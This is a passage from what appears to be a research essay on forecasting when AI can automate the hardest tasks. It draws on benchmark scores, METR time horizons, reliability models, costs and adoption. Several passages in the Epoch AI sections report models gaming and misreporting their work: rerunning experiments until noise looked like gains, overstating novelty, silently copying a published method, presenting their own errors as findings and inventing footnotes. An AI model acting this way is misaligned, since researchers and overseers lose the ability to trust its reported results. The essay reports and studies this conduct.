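In data from Mertens and colleagues, which they compare to a rising tide, AI fails at many short tasks and succeeds at many long ones. So task length, which Tadepalli uses to measure the difficulty of AI research, is a poor guide to which text-based tasks AI will master last. In what Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave", AI could do every task up to some difficulty and none above it. If length measured difficulty, success would then drop from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero at some length. The mostly software tasks behind METR's time horizons come closer to this pattern than the data from Mertens and colleagues do.

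The flat curve also makes it hard to say how fast AI is improving, because the same responses can suggest gradual or explosive progress depending on the measure. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 percent to just over 70 percent. Across task lengths, the gain was 8 to 10 percentage points a year. But because long tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, the same improvement means that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

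The failure rate is more useful for a growth model. It halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which corresponds to an automation rate x of 25 to 32 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's rate for US business since 1950 is 1.7 percent, but it measures what machines actually do across all kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues measured what AI could do, and only on tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model would probably cut the time needed by at least 10 percent.

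The selection of tasks makes a large difference. Suppose that tasks like these account for 40 percent of labour income, that AI can already do 70 percent of them, and that no other work is becoming automatable. An automation rate of 28 percent within this group would mean a rate of 4.7 percent for the economy as a whole. Five years later, the economy-wide rate would be 1.3 percent, because few tasks in the group would be left to automate. The economy would have a long tail of hard tasks that studying the selected ones would not reveal.

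If the trend continues, the best models will produce usable responses to 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power or algorithmic progress could slow. Their data on the trend also cover only 15 months, which is too short to show whether the failure rate will keep halving or level off.

They also found that larger AI models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Compute-based growth models can't represent this difference with a single number for effective compute. If the pattern holds for harder work, automating the tail may depend more on new methods than on bigger models.

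*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) directly relates training compute to productivity. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with the help of one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the improvement to more compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. The gains were smaller when the work required the AI to use tools. But people still did the tasks, so the experiment measured how much faster they work with AI, not what share of tasks AI can automate.

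### Finished work, compared with a professional's

To measure automation, researchers need to compare AI's finished work with a person's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for digital work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks were built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

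Slow adoption could explain some of that difference, but the kind of tasks tested probably explains some too. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and found that their tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is and find the right files before starting, so an AI could match experts on GDPval and still be unable to do their jobs.

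*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger pieces of work. Its 240 freelance projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. For nearly all of them, a professional supplied the brief, the input files, the finished work, its cost and the time it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

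An AI agent gets the same brief and files as a human professional. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's work passes. Mazeika and colleagues judged the work as a whole because a design can satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

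In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. According to Scale AI, which helped build the index, agents did well when they could create an image, a piece of audio or some code from a simple prompt. They struggled to edit complicated material or follow a precise brief with many steps. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model of that name had passed on 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects.

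The automation rate gives a small project the same weight as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues also define "dollars earned", the total value of the projects an agent completes, which is closer to the value-weighted share a growth model needs. If AI does the cheap projects first, its share of the value will be well below 41.3 percent.

### Three curves through two points

The two scores show how much a forecast can depend on the assumed distribution. A logistic curve (close to the lognormal's S-curve), a straight line (log-uniform) and a constant monthly fraction of the remaining projects (Pareto) can all pass exactly through 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 41.3 percent in November 2026:

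| Curve | Months from November 2026 to 90% | Months to 99% | Score in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10 | 19 | 94% |
| Straight line | 16 | 19 | 77% |
| Constant fraction of the remainder | 45 | 104 | 63% |

These curves only illustrate the arithmetic. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, or whether the scores will follow any of them. The third curve implies that AI masters 3.8 percent of the remaining projects each month, equivalent to an x of 47 percent a year. Even at that very fast pace, AI would take years to master the last projects.

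The forecast depends as much on the choice of AI model as on the choice of curve. Three other recent models in Anthropic's table scored between 17.9 and 21.3 percent. With 21.3 percent as the second point, reaching 90 percent takes 19 months on the logistic curve, 48 on the straight line and 125 on the third curve. A score near 41 percent on 240 projects also has a margin of error of about six points.

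By November 2027 the three curves are at least 14 points apart, so a new test score could rule out at least one of them if AI capability keeps growing at a steady pace. A new score would be less useful for measuring the very end of the distribution. When evaluators disagree on up to 6 percent of their judgements, the difference between 95 and 99 percent may reflect their disagreement more than AI capability. A second human freelancer would probably also fail to match the first on some projects.

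### Research work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff tested six models on 11 tasks from their own work, which includes planning experiments, analysing data, designing graphics and writing short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements that staff would apply to a human employee. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or replacement.

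*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82 percent of the requirements, but no model fully met the employee standard on any task.

AI can score 82 percent without finishing any tasks because a finished task has to meet every requirement. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and AI meets each of them independently 82 percent of the time. It would complete the task only about 2 percent of the time. At 97 percent per requirement, it would complete the task a little over half the time. Steady progress on the parts can therefore produce a sudden rise in finished tasks, so a long period with no finished tasks doesn't necessarily mean that success is far off.

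The calculation is probably too optimistic, because some requirements are harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A person who noticed the mistake could fix it in minutes, but an AI that doesn't notice it can finish the whole experiment with a worthless result.

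Models had similar problems on the November research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to catch their own mistakes.

Epoch AI also tested whether AI could invent a new way of training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of time on specialised chips and no internet access. To match human researchers, the models had to improve on a strong existing method by as much as a recent paper had. The paper's technique, which neither model had seen, is self-distillation policy optimisation, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

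GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new the methods were.

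Even models that do well on shorter programming tasks had trouble carrying out the key idea, not just finding it. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published technique without saying so, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments.

The results concern a single invention, so they can't show what share of AI research is this hard, and a score of 15 percent doesn't mean AI can do 15 percent of research. Owen and Bye expect models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The misleading write-ups may matter more for automation than the score. If a researcher has to recheck every result, AI has taken over the experiments but created a new checking task for people.

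*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar division of labour in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. If engineering is easy for AI and judging results is hard, then research too has many easy tasks and a tail of hard ones. Davidson's feedback, which strengthens as AI does more of the research, would then depend on how soon AI can do the hard tasks.

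### How tasks get into a test

Test designers with other aims choose different tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) selected 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance and biology. They left out government, real estate and insurance, and they think building a general test around shares of GDP is a mistake. Their selection makes sense for tracking the best AI models, but a growth model must also cover ordinary sectors.

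The share of work that AI can do depends heavily on which test one consults:

| Test | Kind of work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Digital work from 44 occupations | Parity with experts by early 2026 |
| O*NET text tasks | Written tasks selected for AI potential | Just over 70% usable without edits in 2025, on 90-minute tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 41.3% in November 2026 |
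| GDPx | Advanced work in 11 lucrative fields | 12% in November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Research, writing and graphics | No task fully up to standard in November 2026 |

The tests use different pass marks, and the models come from different dates, so these results can't be treated as five points on one curve. But they show that a modeller could justify almost any current value of f for office work by choosing which test to use.

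Most test designers need tasks that they can put on a computer, describe completely and grade within a reasonable time. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They excluded physical labour, projects that involve dealing with people, and work such as search-engine optimisation, where the results take time to appear. Their final index covers 23 categories. If all 64 had equal weight and AI could do nothing in the other 41, a score of 41.3 percent on the index would become 15 percent across all 64.

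That figure is too low, because not everything they excluded is hard for AI. They also left out back-end software development, which evaluators can't easily judge on a web platform, although programming is one of AI's strengths. A test can therefore leave out easy tasks as well as hard ones. The bias is clearer for physical work. In the study of O*NET tasks, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69 percent of its responses were usable without edits. But the study covered only tasks with a written component, and the models didn't have to repair anything.

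Ease of grading also affects how quickly AI improves. Epoch AI points out that developers find it hard to improve AI's writing partly because they can't easily measure its quality. Tasks with clear right answers are easier to use in both training and tests, so test scores are likely to rise faster than performance on other work. Choosing at random among gradable tasks wouldn't remove this bias.

Designers also tend to choose tasks that recent AI couldn't do, because a test that every model passes is of little use. If all the tasks are just beyond what AI can do, scores start near zero and rise quickly as AI improves, whatever the distribution looks like in the rest of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting work that freelancers had already done. The typical length of the projects they collected matches that of jobs on Upwork.

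A test can also lose its easiest tasks over time. Epoch AI's staff removed a basic chart-making task from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt. They now partly automate that step in their daily work. If they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, scores could stay low while AI takes over most of the organisation's work. To estimate the automated share, they would need to keep those tasks in the sample and count them as done.

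Some hard tasks may be missing from task lists because nobody has noticed them yet. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI became better at writing these questions, the hard part would be understanding a guest's answer and asking a good follow-up. People do this already, but someone listing the tasks in a podcaster's job could easily overlook it.

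Epoch AI has begun a more complete list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Its staff used their own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. They have asked readers to tell them about any tasks they missed.

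## What do capability forecasts imply for the hardest tasks?

To forecast when machines will be able to do even the hardest tasks, a growth modeller needs a measure of AI capability with a known trend and a rule for converting that measure into a share of work. Even a perfect test of today's AI would not be enough. For the measure, forecasters most often use the time horizon published by METR, the evaluator whose figures Tadepalli relies on.

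### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is a task length, measured in the hours a skilled person needs to do the task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, and the agent's 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

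The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire does in two hours than to what an experienced employee does. A long task must also be a connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any time-horizon measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

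In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates supply the end point in *GATE*, had forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A few weeks later a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure is close to the original median, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

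### From a working week to a working year

A full-time month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or a little over 9 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at half of month-long software tasks by around September 2027 and half of year-long ones by autumn 2028.

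At this pace the horizon grows tenfold in 12 months, so even a large error in today's figure would move the dates by only a few months. The errors may well be large. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January 2026 task set, and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later calculated that noise in the task lengths might inflate the best models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30 percent, but couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60 percent. A 60 percent cut would delay every date by less than five months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the dates by about four months.

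The doubling time matters much more. It moved by less than 10 percent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, but none of them tested whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the true doubling time could be different. Progress could also slow. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, tasks that take a working year would be 43 months away, in mid-2030.

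### What 99 percent reliability would take

Succeeding half the time is good enough for code that someone will test anyway, but not for work that goes straight to customers. When a writer at Epoch AI asked an AI agent to move an article onto a newsletter platform, the agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

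The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50 percent horizon into a stricter one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the 50 percent horizon. Setting S to 0.99 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.99), or T/69. An agent with a 27-hour horizon therefore has a 99 percent horizon of about 23 minutes. To multiply that by 69 takes 6.1 doublings, so 99 percent reliability arrives about 22 months after 50 percent reliability at any given length. Month-long tasks would follow in mid-2029 and year-long ones in mid-2030.

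The model is based on the idea that a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. It fitted METR's original data reasonably well with only one parameter per agent. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative that fits about as well without assuming a chain. It uses a method for ranking chess players, with a task's length as its rating. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon T completes a task of length t with probability T/(T + t).

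Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

Ord's model is the case where k equals 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, which means that the failure rate falls with length. That persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the constant rate in February 2026. He puts k at about 0.6 and notes that it has hardly changed as models have improved. A lower k helps on very long tasks but makes short ones less reliable:

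| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Lag from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| Chess-style rating | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 24 months |
| Falling rate (k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 37 months |

We can't tell from the data which of these rows is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull with the S-shaped curve that METR uses, and each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. The two curves nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success and separate only at the extremes, where telling them apart would take more than 10,000 tasks. The most extreme predictions are also hard to believe. For people, k is about 0.37 in the same data, which implies that a professional who succeeds half the time at 27-hour tasks would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of one second or less.

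The falling rate may reflect differences among the tasks more than anything about the agents. As with the pooled fleet of hard drives, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the average rate fall even if the rate within each task were constant. METR has some evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of around that length, it succeeded on every attempt at a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2 percent of tasks.

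For a growth modeller, that is better news than the 84 seconds. Some two-hour tasks were already close to automated when the average success rate was 50 percent. (How close is uncertain, since an agent that succeeds 89 percent of the time also gets six out of six half the time.)

Reliability is also easier to achieve where a machine can check the answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds half the time, seven attempts produce at least one success 99 percent of the time, so a firm can run the agent repeatedly instead of waiting 22 months for that reliability. But repetition doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails, and it works only if the checker can recognise a successful attempt.

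### How far the trend carries over to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. OpenAI has published success rates for work that its own researchers actually hand to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

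At OpenAI, agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The work differed between the two months, and some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data and similar data from Google that benchmark-based forecasts are badly misleading. For the same models at 80 percent success, Naam extrapolates horizons from METR's data that are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If AI improves at METR's pace on both real research and the benchmark, gaps of that size put real research about a year and a half behind.

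Naam also thinks the gap is widening, which would be more serious for the forecasts. OpenAI's four percentages can't confirm or rule this out, because the growth rate they imply depends on how success is assumed to fall with task length. If the failure rate is constant, the implied 50 percent horizon doubled in about seven and a half months. A Weibull curve through each month's two percentages gives a horizon of 35 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every 3.7 months, which is almost exactly METR's pace.

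An 80 percent threshold is in any case a harsh test for real requests, because if more than a fifth of them are impossible as stated, no AI can have an 80 percent horizon at any length. Naam replies to this objection, among others. Still, the figures are lower than OpenAI's description of its progress would suggest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. A month later, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of the delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. An agent that can do some tasks of a given length may still fail at most of them.

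### From a horizon to an automated share

A modeller needs to know how much work comes in tasks of each length to convert a horizon into an automated share. One candidate is Tadepalli's Pareto distribution for AI research (shape parameter 1.31), under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work.

Anthropic's measurements of its own research suggest a much thicker tail. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months in between, each doubling removed only about 16 percent of the work that people still led, which corresponds to a shape parameter of about 0.25. This estimate is useful as a thick-tailed alternative, but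 it rests on two data points, and Claude did some of the rating.

Suppose that tasks longer than 27 hours follow one of these two distributions, and that machines take over a task as soon as the 50 percent horizon reaches it. People would keep these shares of the work:

| Years from November 2026 | 50% horizon | Thin tail (1.31) | Thick tail (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 hours | 5% | 56% |
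| 2 | 2,700 hours | 0.2% | 31% |
| 4 | 140 working years | Almost none | 10% |

Now suppose that machines must be 99 percent reliable and that their failure rate is constant. After two years, people would still do 60 percent of the work under the thin tail and 91 percent under the thick one. The required reliability therefore matters as much as the shape of the tail.

Even the thick tail gives an automation rate x of 58 percent a year. To keep x at the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti measured for US business, each tenfold increase in the horizon would have to automate less than 2 percent of what remains, which would require a very strange distribution of task lengths. If the economy keeps automating at its old rate while horizons grow tenfold a year, it is more likely that something other than length prevents most tasks from being automated.

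Outside software, there is good evidence that a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Mertens and colleagues found that success on written tasks hardly depended on length. In February 2026 an Epoch AI writer picked three tasks from their own job and guessed when AI would have an even chance of doing each properly. The writer guessed late 2027 for rebuilding the web interface of *GATE*, which would take a person several days, and mid-2028 for moving a finished article onto two websites, a tedious two-hour job. The latest guess, around the end of 2028, was for writing the article, although the writer found that much easier than the programming.

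The two-hour job was late because it involves clicking around a screen. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, but grew at about the same rate. A headline horizon of 27 hours would therefore correspond to 16 to 40 minutes for visual computer use. If horizons grow tenfold a year, visual computer use lags by 19 to 24 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds only a year of delay, as long as every kind of task improves at the same pace.

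Some tasks have no trend to extrapolate because models have yet to succeed at them. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A success rate of zero could stay there for years or jump with the next model, and METR's time horizon, which is measured on checkable tasks, does little to predict either outcome.

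### Forecasts of human-level AI

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach the end of the task distribution without modeling the distribution itself. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65 percent for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. METR's trend reaches a horizon of about 350 hours by the end of 2027, with a 99 percent horizon of about five hours if the failure rate is constant. The forecast fits this trend if ordinary cognitive work consists mostly of tasks shorter than two months and tolerates a fair number of mistakes. Even if the forecast is right, AI may still be unable to do some expert work that the typical person can't do.

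Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly and expects it later. The Free Press Journal, in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), reported that he expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. If he is right, the tail of hard cognitive tasks is finite, and machines will be able to do all of them by about late 2029.

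Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915. If this counts as a task of eight working years, METR's extrapolated horizon reaches it in August 2029, which is inside Hassabis's window. The agreement is worth little, because many physicists worked for eight years without discovering anything comparable. Task length measures how long the successful attempt took and leaves out how hard the theory was to find.

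OpenAI has a narrower target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The trend gives a 50 percent horizon of three and a half working months by then, but it doesn't measure whether the researcher would choose good questions.

Faster AI research could bring all these dates forward. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. By Davidson's formula, AI that does 26 percent of research speeds it up by a factor of 1.35 to 2.5, so METR's estimate is about what his model would predict. But METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

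In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed. He also thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing for experiments rules out economists' strongest bottleneck views. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating, because that shortage could appear later. How long the tail of hardest tasks lasts depends on whether progress does keep accelerating. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, year-long tasks would be 11 months away instead of 22.

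The Epoch AI writer expects AI to do large chunks of their job between 2027 and 2029. For "a handful more years" after that, the writer expects to manage AI systems, deal with their odd weaknesses and do whatever is hardest to hand over. This last stage is short by Jones's standards but long by Legg's.

All these forecasts concern cognitive work. METR's agents work at a computer, and deriving general relativity requires no physical labor. AGI as Hassabis defines it could arrive when he predicts while most physical tasks remain to be automated, for the same reasons that Figure's robots can't yet do all the housework.

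### From feasible to affordable

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If AI can do a task but costs a hundred times a worker's wage, it would become competitive in about 1.8 years at that rate. It would take 6.6 years if costs only halved each year, as assumed in the computer-vision analysis that Thompson and colleagues cite.

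Bringing a checkable task to 99 percent reliability takes seven attempts, which can cost up to seven times as much as one. Nine months of falling prices would offset that increase, so for checkable work, the delay from cost is short compared with the uncertainty about the tail.

The cost of checking AI output falls more slowly than the cost of running the AI. Suppose a worker charges $100 for a task, an AI run costs $1,000 and a person must spend $60 worth of time reviewing the result. The AI route costs $1,060 now, $137 after a year, $66 after two, and little less after that. If the review costs $110, the firm never automates the task, even when the run is free. OpenAI faced the problem of checking after it released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

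The most capable agents aren't cheap in absolute terms either. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That may be worth paying for an AI company. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Most employers outside the industry wouldn't pay nearly that much, so they will probably automate the same tasks a year or two later, when prices have fallen.

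### From affordable to adopted

AI companies adopt AI within months. Claude's share of Anthropic's research went from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year, and agents at OpenAI now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day on average, an elevenfold increase. Adoption is easiest at these companies because they build the tools, understand the failures and need nobody's permission to reorganise their work. OpenAI's researchers still complain of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

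Adoption has been much slower elsewhere, with Jones giving a delay of 50 years for electricity and computers. Suppose AI could do every task tomorrow, and organisations then handed over a constant fraction of the remaining work to it each year. That fraction would be the automation rate x, regardless of the difficulty distribution. If organisations handed over nine tenths of the work within 50 years, x would be 4.6 percent and, with σ at 0.5, the growth limit would be about 9 percent a year. If they took ten years, x would be 23 percent and the limit 46 percent.

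If adoption followed the first timetable, it would almost completely hide how much later AI became able to do the hardest tasks. A task that becomes feasible for AI in 2028 and one that becomes feasible in 2035 could both be automated in most workplaces only in the 2050s, so even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would be little help in predicting growth before 2040. On the AI companies' timetable, by contrast, the hardest tasks would start to hold back output within a few years.
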